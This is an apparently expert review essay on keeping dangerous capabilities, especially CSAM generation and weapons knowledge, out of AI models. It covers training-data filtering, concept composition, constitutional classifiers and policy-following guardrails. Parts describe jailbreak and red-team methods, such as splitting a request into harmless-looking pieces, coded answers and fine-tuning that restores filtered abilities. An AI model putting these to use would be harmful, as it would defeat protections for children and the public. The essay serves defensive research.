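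Even with better questions, a high score would be weak evidence of danger, because a model can know many facts about viruses without being much help with planning, laboratory work or troubleshooting, all of which an attacker needs. A low score is somewhat better evidence of safety, since a model that lacks basic virology is unlikely to give good advice on advanced virology. But precursor knowledge is public almost by definition, so an attacker may be able to get it from a textbook and ask the model only for the missing part.

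An organisation with access to restricted questions could check WMDP as a proxy by giving several models both sets of questions and comparing their scores. A strong correlation would support using WMDP to compare unmodified models, though it might arise only because more capable models do better on every test. If a developer deliberately removes the proxy knowledge from a model, its WMDP score can fall more than its hazardous knowledge does, and a correlation among unmodified models would not reveal this.

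## Combining lawful concepts into a forbidden one

A developer can also try to keep a capability out of a model by controlling its training data. For CSAM, the obvious step is to remove every illegal image before training. Developers should do this anyway, because the images are illegal and show real victims, but it does not remove the capability, because models can combine concepts they learned separately. This ability is called concept composition. A model that has learned from lawful images what children look like, and from other lawful images what adult sexual content looks like, may be able to combine them.

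The ability to combine concepts is also much of what makes image generators useful. Few photographs show an astronaut riding a tortoise, but a good model can draw one. A developer who wants to keep that ability has to decide which lawful concept to remove from the training data, and how thoroughly.

### How image models learn to combine concepts

Most of the work described here uses diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps, guided by a text or a label. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) studied how such models learn to combine concepts, using deliberately simple pictures that varied in shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small), which gives eight classes. The "concept distance" between two classes is the number of properties in which they differ. The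 researchers trained a model on large red circles and the three classes at a distance of one from them, then asked it for the other four. The hardest of these was the small blue triangle, at a distance of two from the nearest training class.

The model learned its training classes first. It began to produce the classes at distance one after about 20 passes through the data, and the small blue triangle quite suddenly after about 40. Okawa and colleagues explain the suddenness by multiplication, since a picture counts as correct only if every property is right. In their toy version, a model needs n separate abilities and has a probability p of acquiring each one at every training step. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

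(1 − (1 − p)ᵗ)ⁿ.

With p = 1% and n = 3, the model has a 63% chance of having any given ability after 100 steps, but only a 25% chance of having all three. After 300 steps, the chances are 95% and 86%. A developer who tested for the combination early in training could therefore find almost no sign of it, even though the model had already made substantial progress in learning the parts.

The most hopeful finding for data filtering is that the model needed a minimum number of examples of a class before it could use the new property in combinations. Okawa and colleagues varied the number of examples of one class from 0 to 300 and found that about ten large blue circles were enough for colour, while shape had a different threshold. They suggest that a developer may not need a perfect filter if it can keep the number of examples of a sensitive concept below such a threshold. They also warn against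 applying their results directly to large models. The difference between colour and shape is another reason for caution, because a threshold measured for one concept may not hold for another.

Composition can also fail unpredictably. In the same paper, Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew lizards and goldfish in unusual colours but struggled with pandas, changing the background or the lighting instead. In another test, the small model's training data included one property only in combination with triangles, and the model could not separate the two afterwards. This limitation is unlikely to help prevent the generation of CSAM, since children and adult sexual content each appear on the web in many other contexts.

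How well a model combines concepts also depends on its design. Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025), in *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, trained several kinds of model on four of the eight combinations of gender, hair colour and smile. A diffusion model could then draw an unsmiling man with blond hair, a combination it had never seen. MaskGIT, which assembles images from a fixed vocabulary of discrete tokens, produced a badly distorted face. By changing one part of the design at a time, they traced most of the difference to the training objective. Models that predict continuous values combined concepts much better than models that choose among tokens. Combination also became unreliable when the researchers hid each label 10% of the time during training. A developer could in principle choose a design that combines concepts badly, or train on vaguer captions,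 but the model would then lose harmless combinations along with the forbidden one.

### Blond hair and eyeglasses

Kale and colleagues tested whether a model could combine two traits in images of faces when no training image showed both. They trained on 4,000 photographs of blond people without eyeglasses and between 64 and 4,000 photographs of people with eyeglasses who were not blond, so any blond person in eyeglasses that the model generated was a new combination. About 0.1% of the generated images showed this combination with 750 eyeglasses images in training, and 1.5% did with 1,000.

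For these rates, the researchers generated images either with no guidance or with a fixed average of the class labels, and reported whichever gave more combinations. They regard the result as a measure of what the model tends to produce, not what it can produce. In a second experiment, with black hair instead of blond, they tested capability by steering the model more effectively towards both concepts. The combination then appeared in 9% of images when the model had trained on 64 eyeglasses images, and in 27% when it had trained on 250. Hair colour may explain part of the gap between the experiments, but the second experiment's figures are more relevant for safety because an offender would use whatever steering worked best. Kale and colleagues conclude that partial cleaning of training data may work but would have to be thorough, and they leave open how the threshold changes in larger models.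 Their model had 295 million parameters and produced images of 128 × 128 pixels.

### A security game

To judge a filter, a developer needs a measure of how hard it still is to obtain the forbidden image. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, by Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, adapts one from cryptography, where researchers often define security as a game that an attacker should almost never win. The game has four steps:

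1. The attacker may alter the model M by some procedure T, which gives a new model M′ = T(M). An attacker who can only send prompts leaves the model as it is.
2. The attacker draws a prompt p and some starting noise z from a chosen strategy.
3. The model generates an image x = M′(p, z).
4. A labelling function L describes the image. The attacker wins if L(x) matches the label the attacker wanted.

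Besides whether an image is CSAM, the label can include whether it looks like a photograph, how old the child appears, or whether the child resembles a particular victim. These details matter because a filter might stop an attacker from getting one kind of image but not another.

Ideally, no attacker could win with any alteration, prompt or noise. Nobody can prove that about today's models, and nobody can test every possibility. Cretu and colleagues therefore ask how long a given attacker needs. Let r be the probability of success on one attempt. If attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The number of attempts needed for confidence α, written Q_α, is the smallest n for which

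1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α.

Suppose r = 0.2 and α = 0.95. After 13 attempts the probability of having succeeded is 94.5%, which falls just short, and after 14 it is 95.6%. So Q is 14. The table applies the formula to this case and to the four rates from Kale and colleagues:

| Success rate per attempt | Attempts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 27% | 10 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 9% | 32 |
| 1.5% | 199 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

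A defence is good enough against this attacker if

t₁ + t₂ · Q_α ≥ t_max,

where t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to generate and check one image, and t_max is a period the developer chooses. Cretu and colleagues give 20 years as an example. If each image takes a minute, a success rate of 0.1% holds the attacker up for about 50 hours. Holding out for 20 years would require a success rate of about one in 3.5 million. A developer would have to generate and check roughly ten million images without a single success to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was that low.

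Assuming that attempts are independent favours the defender, since real attackers notice which prompts work and build on them. Offenders can also share what they learn, split the cost of computing, and wait. Cretu and colleagues therefore treat a low Q as good evidence that a defence is inadequate, but they do not treat a high Q as proof that it is sufficient.

### Choosing which concept to filter

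Concept filtering removes every training example that shows a chosen concept before the model is trained. Formally, a concept c is a property together with a function L_c that is true for an image if the image shows something with that property. The developer trains on the full dataset D without D_C′, the part that shows any concept in a chosen set C′. This set can include concepts other than the unwanted one. For CSAM it must, because a model can combine lawful concepts to produce the unwanted one.

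US law defines CSAM as a visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Removing all depictions of children, or all depictions of sexually explicit conduct, from a dataset therefore removes CSAM and also one of the two concepts a model would need to combine. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend removing depictions of children from any dataset that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations. Cretu and colleagues were the first to assess whether such filtering works.

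They chose to remove images of children, on the grounds that "child" is narrower and less ambiguous than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers anyone under 18, in photographs or art, even if the image shows only part of the body. The definition is broad because a model could learn from a painting or sculpture what a filter had kept it from learning from photographs.

The developer must also choose which parts of the model to train from scratch. A text-to-image model has a text encoder, a component that compresses and restores images, and a large network that generates images. Developers normally train only the large network and reuse existing versions of the other two. Cretu and colleagues did the same in their main experiments, so their filtered models still used a text encoder that had learned about children from someone else's data.

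### How many children a filter finds

Large training sets contain far too many images for people to label by hand at reasonable cost, so the filter has to be automatic. Cretu and colleagues tested more than 20 detection methods, including age estimators, models that answer questions about an image, and searches for words in captions. The main test used about 10,000 captioned images of people from a public dataset called CC3M, of which 1,675 showed a child. The table gives the method that found the most children with each kind of input:

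| Input | Children found | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% |
| Image only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Image and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |

The last method flags an image if either a question-answering model or a long list of words for children gives a match. Combining the two finds more children but also keeps the false positives of both. Across all of CC3M, the method removed 27.2% of the images, about three without a child for every one with a child.

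On LAION-Face, a much larger collection of images with visible faces, the best method found 92.4% of children. But it relied on paid commercial services and would have taken an estimated 11,920 days to process the dataset one image at a time. The researchers instead used the CC3M method, which found only 87.3% of children on LAION-Face.

Even a 94% filter leaves a great deal behind in a large dataset. Suppose a developer starts with ten million images of children:

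| Share of children found | Images of children left |
|---|---|
| 87.3% | 1,270,000 |
| 94% | 600,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 |

*How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimates that text-to-image models need between 200 and 600 training images to imitate a person's face or an artist's style. Childhood is a much broader concept than one face, so this range is not a threshold for children. But 600,000 images is a thousand times the top of that range, and getting down to 600 would require a detector that found 99.994% of children.

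A detector is more likely to miss a 16-year-old than a toddler, and a child in the background than one in a portrait, so the images that remain are not a random sample. Cretu and colleagues suggest finding out which images of children contribute to the harmful capability, so that developers can concentrate on detecting those. A 94% filter may be more effective than that figure suggests if distant or partial views contribute little, or less effective if a few thousand clear portraits are enough to produce the capability.

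### What the filtered models could still do

Cretu and colleagues trained text-to-image models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both datasets, using the design of Stable Diffusion 1. They kept the starting weights, the order of the data and the random noise the same, so that only the filter differed. Their proxy for CSAM was a child wearing glasses. They prompted the models first with 900 prompts built from a template, then with an automated search for prompts that worked better.

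The researchers recruited 1,135 people online to judge the results. Each person rated 12 images, without knowing in advance that some were AI-generated, on a scale from −3 (very confident that the image did not show a child wearing glasses) to 3 (very confident that it did). Any positive score counted as a success for the attacker.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training images before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
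| Estimated images of children left | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed, template prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed, automated search | 9 | 7 |
| Mean apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Mean apparent age, filtered, template prompts | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Mean apparent age, filtered, automated search | 14.6 | 13.9 |

With template prompts, the filter lowered raters' confidence by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 on LAION-Face, on a scale with a range of six. But needing 12 attempts, which corresponds to a success rate of 22% to 24%, would delay an attacker by minutes. LAION-Face, the larger dataset, was easier to exploit, and Cretu and colleagues infer that filters would do worse still on the billions of images that companies use. The comparison only partly supports this, because LAION-Face also differs from CC3M in its focus on faces and in how well the filter worked. The filter left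 children in about 2% of the remaining LAION-Face images, against 0.6% for CC3M.

Filtering changed the apparent age more than the number of attempts. After filtering, the people raters took for children looked like teenagers instead of seven-year-olds, likely in part because the filter removed younger children more reliably. This could matter because some offenders look for children of a particular age and some US states punish material that shows younger children more severely. The older appearance does not make the output lawful, because a 15-year-old is a child under the definition. It also makes the count of successes less certain, because raters find it harder to tell a 15-year-old from a young adult than to recognise a small child.

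Cretu and colleagues also found that someone able to change a filtered model's weights could with little effort restore most of what filtering had removed, even when the filtering was perfect.

Perfect filtering looked better against prompts alone. To imitate perfect filtering, the researchers asked a version of Stable Diffusion whose training ended before November 2022 for a Pokémon character released that month. They tried its name and 20 written descriptions, each five times, and never obtained it. A hundred failures are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 3%. A cartoon creature with an arbitrary design may also be harder to reconstruct from other concepts than a child, who shares most features with an adult.

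### Playgrounds and mothers

Images of children also show other things, so removing them changes what a model learns about those things too. Cretu and colleagues first checked for this damage with a standard measure of image quality and found almost no significant change. They then generated images of three concepts that often appear with children, "playground", "mother" and "woman", and had people rate the images.

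The filtered LAION-Face model was much worse at drawing playgrounds, with raters' confidence down by 2.3 points. Every image in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in a playground are mostly children's, so the filter probably removed most of the playground images. The CC3M model showed no significant loss, perhaps because more than half of CC3M's images contain no people and enough images of empty playgrounds remained.

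Both filtered models could still draw mothers, but the women looked 12.5 years older for CC3M and 8.8 years older for LAION-Face. A photograph of a young mother is more likely to include a small child. The filtered LAION-Face model also drew more of its women and mothers as paintings or other stylised figures.

A filter with fewer false positives solved some of these problems and caused others. On LAION-Face, the mothers no longer looked significantly older. On CC3M, the model drew fewer recognisable playgrounds than one trained on unfiltered data. The cruder filter had not significantly reduced their number. Cretu and colleagues expect larger datasets to make the affected concepts easier to draw, since more examples survive filtering, but not to correct the bias in who appears in the images.

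### Removing all people

A more drastic option is to remove all images of people from the training data. *GLIDE* (2021), by Alex Nichol and colleagues at OpenAI, describes an early attempt. The researchers started with several hundred million images and built a classifier to detect people, tuned to miss fewer than 1% of them. In a separate check on 1,024 images, they found no people in those the classifier had passed. They trained a small model on the remaining images and tried to make it draw people with adversarial prompts, but got no recognisable images of humans.

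This is the best filtering result discussed here, and it came from an imperfect filter. Finding no misses in a sample of that size cannot rule out people in about 0.3% of the remaining images, or 300,000 in every hundred million. Either the filter was much better than the sample could show, or the model needed more examples of people than it received. The model had only 300 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current models.

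Filtering also had limits that more thorough detection would not have fixed. When Nichol and colleagues paired the filtered model with a public image-recognition model trained on unfiltered data, the combination produced some recognisable facial expressions, though it did no better than existing programs. The filtered model also drew orange triangles and recycling symbols less accurately, probably because it had less training data. Few customers want a general image generator that cannot draw people, though a company might accept this in a tool that designs wallpaper or furniture.

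### Removing adult sexual content

The other half of the legal definition may be a more practical target, because many commercial services do not want to produce pornography anyway. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed training images that an automatic detector scored as highly explicit. But Cretu and colleagues note that other researchers later showed the models could still generate sexually explicit content.

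Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, measured how such output depends on the training data. They trained the same model repeatedly on collections with different shares of unsafe images, a category that included nudity and sexual content but also violence, weapons and self-harm. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 were attempts to elicit something unsafe. A classifier judged the results:

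| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Unsafe output rises steeply with the first small share of unsafe training images and then nearly levels off, so a weak filter achieves little. Cutting the unsafe share from 9.6% to 5% lowered unsafe output by less than one percentage point, while removing the last 1.2% lowered it by four points. A filter that caught 94% of the unsafe images in the most contaminated dataset would leave a share of about 0.6%. Friedrich and colleagues also trained a model at that level, and about 18.4% of its output was unsafe on a smaller set of prompts. By these figures, a 94% filter gives roughly four-fifths of the benefit of removing everything the classifier can find.

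The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images in the training data, 20.6% of the model's output was unsafe when the dataset had eight million images and 26.2% when it had one million. Doubling the length of training at a fixed share made almost no difference. A fixed threshold such as 64 or 1,000 images may therefore be too simple. In the eyeglasses experiment, the number of eyeglasses images and their share of the data rose together, so either could have caused the sharp increase. If the effect depends on the share, the 600,000 children that a 94% filter misses would affect a model less in a dataset of five billion images than in one of fifty million. However, the largest dataset in the unsafe-image experiment had under nine million images, and both the number and the share may matter at larger scales.

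After Friedrich and colleagues removed every training image that their classifier had flagged, the model still produced unsafe images. Suspecting that the classifier had missed some, they rebuilt the dataset from images that four classifiers all labeled safe, but the rate of unsafe output fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. With real web photographs instead of synthetic training images, it rose to 23.1%. Using a text encoder that other researchers had trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered it to 9.6%. The team concludes that the model probably composes unsafe images from individually safe parts, though they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not observe it directly. Their broad categories may also explain some of the remaining unsafe output, since a model hardly needs to have seen unsafe images to draw a weapon or a disaster.

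Two of their results support filtering sexual content in particular. Nudity and sexual content depended more strongly on the training data than any other category did, whereas hate and self-harm showed no clear relation to it. Filtering also did not measurably reduce image quality. The second result deserves some caution, because the quality measures were averages over many prompts, like the one that had failed to reveal the missing playgrounds. Models trained without nudity might draw medical illustrations or classical sculpture badly without this showing in the averages.

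Further training also reduced the benefit of filtering. After ordinary further training on attractive, entirely safe images, the unsafe output of the model with the cleanest training data rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. Filtering still helped somewhat, since models with more contaminated data did worse after the same training. But a developer who tests a model only before such training would overestimate its safety. With harmless prompts, all the models produced about 1% unsafe output, so ordinary use would not reveal the difference between them.

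Friedrich and colleagues did not train or test on CSAM, and they warn against using their figures as evidence about illegal content. Their experiment mostly concerns removing images that already show the unwanted thing. A developer who removes adult content to prevent CSAM also assumes that a model with a poor grasp of sexual content will be unable to combine it with children. The multiplication that Okawa's group described suggests this combination would at least become less likely, because a model can't produce a combination more reliably than it produces the weakest part.

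### Is a child wearing glasses a fair stand-in?

Cretu and colleagues chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child, and because the images raise no ethical concern. They acknowledge that CSAM is more complex and that they cannot check whether their results carry over to it.

Several differences suggest that glasses are the easier combination, so the experiment may make filtering look worse than it is. Glasses are a small addition to a face and leave the rest of the picture unchanged, while sexually explicit conduct involves the whole body and often how several people relate to one another. The real harm is probably further from the training data in concept distance, and models learn more distant combinations later and less reliably. *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models* (2025) found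 that every model it tested struggled to combine relations with objects, but this is only indirect evidence because the models were recognising images, not generating them.

The filtered datasets also probably contained some children wearing glasses. If one in 50 of the remaining children wore them, the CC3M model was trained on about 200 joint examples and the LAION-Face model on about 10,000. Some of the apparent composition may therefore be ordinary learning from images the filter missed. The equivalent for the real harm would be CSAM left in the training data, which developers try to remove separately with hashes and classifiers. The blond-hair experiment had no joint examples, so it avoids this problem, but its concepts are even further from the real harm.

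Other differences could make the test understate the risk. The models were small by commercial standards, and larger models trained on more data are better at combining concepts. Glasses partly hide the face, which could make raters less sure that they were looking at a child and so lower the attacker's measured success. The proxy also requires a face, but the Brazilian police images showed that a substantial share of real CSAM does not include one. A filter that is good at finding faces could therefore do well on the glasses test and still leave a model able to produce CSAM without faces.

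Filtering failed in the glasses experiment on what may be an easy combination, so it could in principle still succeed on a harder one. Had it stopped the easy combination, a developer would have had some reason to expect it to stop the harder one too. However, offenders already produce realistic CSAM with image models, so current technology is clearly capable of the real combination, although many of them use models adapted for the purpose. A developer who relies on the combination being too difficult would need evidence for that, which the glasses experiment does not provide.

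A more demanding proxy would help, such as one that involves posture, the whole body and the relation between two people, all in innocent scenes. But Cretu and colleagues point out that the combination's absence after filtering means something only if the unfiltered model can produce it, and that for complex scenes this may require training on far more data than academic researchers can afford.

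## Written specifications in place of examples

A developer can describe the harm in a written specification instead of finding a lawful stand-in for it. Developers use these specifications to generate artificial training examples, teach chat models to reason about the rules before answering, and instruct classifiers that read the rules each time they make a judgment.

### Rules that generate training data

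The best-tested system of this kind comes from Anthropic. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call their specification a constitution. It lists forbidden and permitted categories in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals, for example, and permits explanations of high-school chemistry. The researchers turn the list into a pair of classifiers in four steps:

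1. A "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic has not trained to refuse, writes requests that cover the categories, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
2. Language models and other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques.
3. A helpful-only model reads descriptions of known attacks and invents new ones.
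4. The researchers fine-tune two language models on the results, together with harmless text from contractors. One screens the user's input, and the other screens the answer while the main model is still writing it.

The output classifier has to stop a harmful answer before it is complete, so it learns to predict after every token whether the whole answer will turn out harmful. For an answer of T tokens with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

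λ · L_next + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T.

Here p_t is the classifier's probability of harm after t tokens, and BCE is a standard penalty for wrong probabilities. For a harmful answer, the penalty is 0.11 if the probability is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. L_next is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which the researchers keep as a stabiliser with weight λ.

They tested a first version by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, although nine did so for more than six. This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much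 for any company to use it in a product.

A second version, with a longer list of permitted topics and smaller classifiers, was practical. It cut the success rate of automated attacks about chemical weapons from 86% to under 5%; Anthropic later gave the figure as 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model.

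The test included 5,681 attacks built with techniques that the researchers had kept out of training. But all were attempts to get answers to the same ten questions, in a field that the constitution described. The result is good evidence that the classifiers can handle new ways of asking for a known harm, but it doesn't show whether they can handle a harm that the constitution leaves out.

The grading also depended on models. A helpful-only model answered each question, another model turned those answers into a list of expected points, and a grader counted how many points an attacker had obtained. This measures how much of the model's own knowledge the classifiers hold back, but not whether that knowledge is correct.

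### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless-looking pieces of a longer text, or have the model answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the question. These tricks make the model less capable. Its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one such attack and to 32.3% under another. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, worry that the difference between the two attacks' scores means attackers could find a trick that weakens the model less.

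The main remedy is an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. To save compute, the system first screens exchanges with a classifier that needs less of it, and passes on only the suspicious ones. In the final system, this first stage is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations. The main model has already calculated these activations, so the probe adds almost no compute. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the system then combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier.

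A "high-risk vulnerability" in the table below is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The cost column compares each system's cost with that of the previous generation.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Cost | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
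| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The cost saving is large and clear, but the improvement in security is less certain because the vulnerability counts are small. At the previous generation's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The systems also guarded different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

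Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. Their own rebuilt version of the earlier system had a refusal rate of 0.073%, so most of the drop from 0.38% to 0.05% came before the new design.

In about 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts working outside the bounty programme found some for the two-stage version, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In one comparison, the researchers used attacks only from people "whose exchanges were never used for classifier training". This implies they had trained on other people's attacks, so the current classifiers probably get part of their strength from collected examples as well as from the written rules.

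### Models that reason from the rules

Developers can also teach a chat model the text of a policy directly, instead of the usual method of showing it many requests with good responses and letting it infer the policy. *Deliberative alignment*, published by Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI in December 2024, introduces a way to do this and describes how the company used it for its o-series reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

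OpenAI first trains a model to be helpful, without any safety data. It gives the model a request together with the relevant part of the policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A second model, also given the policy, filters the results. OpenAI deletes the policy text from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so the model learns to recall the rules without being shown them. In a final round of reinforcement learning, the second model scores new answers against the policy.

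The method does not require people to write the answers or the reasoning, but it still needs requests sorted by type of harm. For a prohibited harm, developers therefore need realistic harmful requests but no harmful answers. OpenAI reported that the method generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety situations, but its announcement gave no figures for this.

Other groups have since built open versions. *STAR-1* (2025) bases a policy for each of eight categories of harm on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. In *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025) have several copies of a model criticise and extend one another's reasoning about five short policies. An automated grader scored how closely the reasoning followed the policies on a scale from 1 to 5, giving this method 4.27 and a single model working alone 3.85. Both versions start from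 collections of harmful requests.

The method may also leave the underlying model's harmful tendencies in place. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained six small models on safety reasoning written by larger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still gave some unsafe answers. Many of the harmful requests that got an unsafe answer on a single try got safe answers more than half the time when the models answered each request eight times. Inside the network, the unsafe answers were also more like those of the original model.

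Pathmanathan and Huang used this to build a filter that generates eight answers and keeps the one least like the original model's. The filter reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. In their results, average scores fell by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge, though they describe the loss of general ability as minimal. Generating eight answers also takes more computation than generating one.

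### Classifiers that read the policy

A classifier can read written rules along with each item it judges, instead of learning the rules from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that take a policy and a piece of text, reason about how the policy applies and return a verdict. Developers can change the rules by editing the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI recommends the models for developers who lack enough examples to train a classifier, as developers do when collecting those examples is prohibited.

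The models follow the design of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained it by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts, so it learned from labelled examples how to apply a policy. Those examples need not have shown the harm that a later policy describes. Using this approach for harms whose examples may not be collected depends on whether the skill transfers to unfamiliar policies.

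OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once and got credit for a text only if every verdict was right. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller 43.6%. The original models they were built from scored about 32%, and Safety Reasoner scored 52.2%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies. A classifier that is right 92.6% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would also score about 46%. OpenAI does not state whether the models had already seen the test policies in training, and it acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better.

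Later benchmarks test changes of policy more directly. *SingGuard* (2026) measures what happens when the supplied policy forbids something that a standard policy allows, or the reverse:

| Model | Still forbidden | Still allowed | Newly allowed | Newly forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 52.4% | 94.4% | 73.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 64.8% | 93.2% | 73.6% | 51.8% |
| SingGuard, slow version | 75.8% | 91.6% | 72.2% | 57.0% |

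Every item in the last column breaks the new rule, and the best model in the table misses 43% of them, compared with 24% of the items that a standard policy also forbids. Training on familiar harms therefore seems to help a classifier enforce new rules, though less well than the usual ones.

For images, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) keeps some policy definitions out of training and tests on them separately. One image guardrail, SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 62.5% on the familiar kinds of policy and 39.5% on the held-out ones. A different research group trained this guardrail on its own data, so part of the gap may be there only because the held-out definitions were harder.

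A classifier may score well while making little use of the rules it is given. *LPG* (2026) tested for this by taking texts that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy, and checking whether the verdict changed to "safe", as it should. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guardrail that accepts custom policies, did so in only 36%, apparently because it relied on a general notion of harm learned in training.

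That habit is harmless when the policy forbids something the training covered, and the rule against CSAM will not be removed. But it means good results on familiar harms are weak evidence that the classifier would follow a rule about an unfamiliar one. *UniGuard* (2026) avoids some of this confusion by training without policies and testing on benchmarks that supply them. Systems are still difficult to compare because, as *SafePyramid* (2026) observes, researchers have not agreed on what following a custom policy should involve.

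### What the model must already know

The case for specifications, and the main limit on them, can be set out as an argument:

1. A specification consists of words, and a model has to connect the words to the things it judges.
2. It can do this through concepts it learned in pretraining (the first, general stage of training), or through new examples that fit the specification.
3. For a prohibited harm, the developer cannot collect the new examples, so a person or a model has to create them.
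4. The creator must understand the harm well enough to produce realistic examples, and must be legally allowed to produce them.
5. A specification can therefore replace collected examples only if the model already knows the concept or if a capable generator may lawfully write the examples.

When the generator is a model, the second option partly depends on the first, because some model must already have learned the concept. Constitutional Classifiers, for example, transfer a helpful-only model's knowledge to a smaller classifier that takes less compute to run, but they add no knowledge that the model lacked. This may be enough for a chatbot, which cannot reveal information it does not have. The approach is weak when the main model has more knowledge than the generator or can work out an answer the generator never wrote.

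Recognising a harmful subject takes much less knowledge than causing the harm. A model can tell that a question concerns bomb design without knowing the answer. That is useful, but distinguishing a physics student's question from a dangerous one takes more detailed knowledge. In the nuclear case, Anthropic turned to government experts for that knowledge.

### Text requests and images

The argument for written specifications is strongest for text requests, because in most fields a developer can lawfully write a request for something that is illegal to possess. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built 100 pairs of requests in each of 11 categories, including child abuse. Each pair had a harmful request and a harmless one on a similar subject in similar words. A developer could train or test refusals on such pairs without holding any abuse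 material, though invented requests may not resemble real ones.

Written answers are harder to handle safely and legally. Constitutional Classifiers need harmful answers for training, so the developer ends up with an organised collection of them, which in dangerous biology is itself a hazard. Accurate answers about weapon design might be "born classified", meaning classified from the moment they are written. Countries also differ on whether text-only sexual material about children is illegal.

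Generating images of CSAM is itself an offence, so developers cannot create examples from a written specification and must rely on what the model learned in pretraining. A vision model that understands age and sexually explicit conduct separately could in principle apply a legal definition that combines them. In the Brazilian police test, the older system, which combined separate detectors, found only 64% of the real material. A modern model that processes the whole image may do better, but its developer could not lawfully test whether it does.

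Another possibility is to guard the image generator's text input. In *CGCE*, Nguyen and Patel (2025) have a language model write pairs of image prompts that differ only in whether they contain the unwanted concept. They train a small classifier to tell the two apart by their embeddings, which requires no images. When the classifier detects the concept in a prompt, the method adjusts the prompt's embedding step by step until the classifier's score falls, and the generator makes the image from the adjusted embedding.

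For adult nudity, the classifier recognised more than 99% of over 3,000 prompts, many from collections designed to defeat safeguards. It also flagged 7% to 11% of ordinary image captions, depending on the text encoder. A false positive does less harm here than in a filter that blocks requests, because the user still receives a picture, though possibly an altered one. The same approach could work for CSAM where the law allows the text pairs. The developer could measure how many forbidden prompts the classifier recognised, but not whether the images generated after the adjustment were safe.

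### Refusal of categories left out of training

If a model trained to refuse several kinds of harm also refused a kind missing from its training, developers could rely less on examples of any particular harm. They could test this directly by leaving one category out of refusal training and counting how many requests in that category the trained model refuses, then repeating this for each other category.

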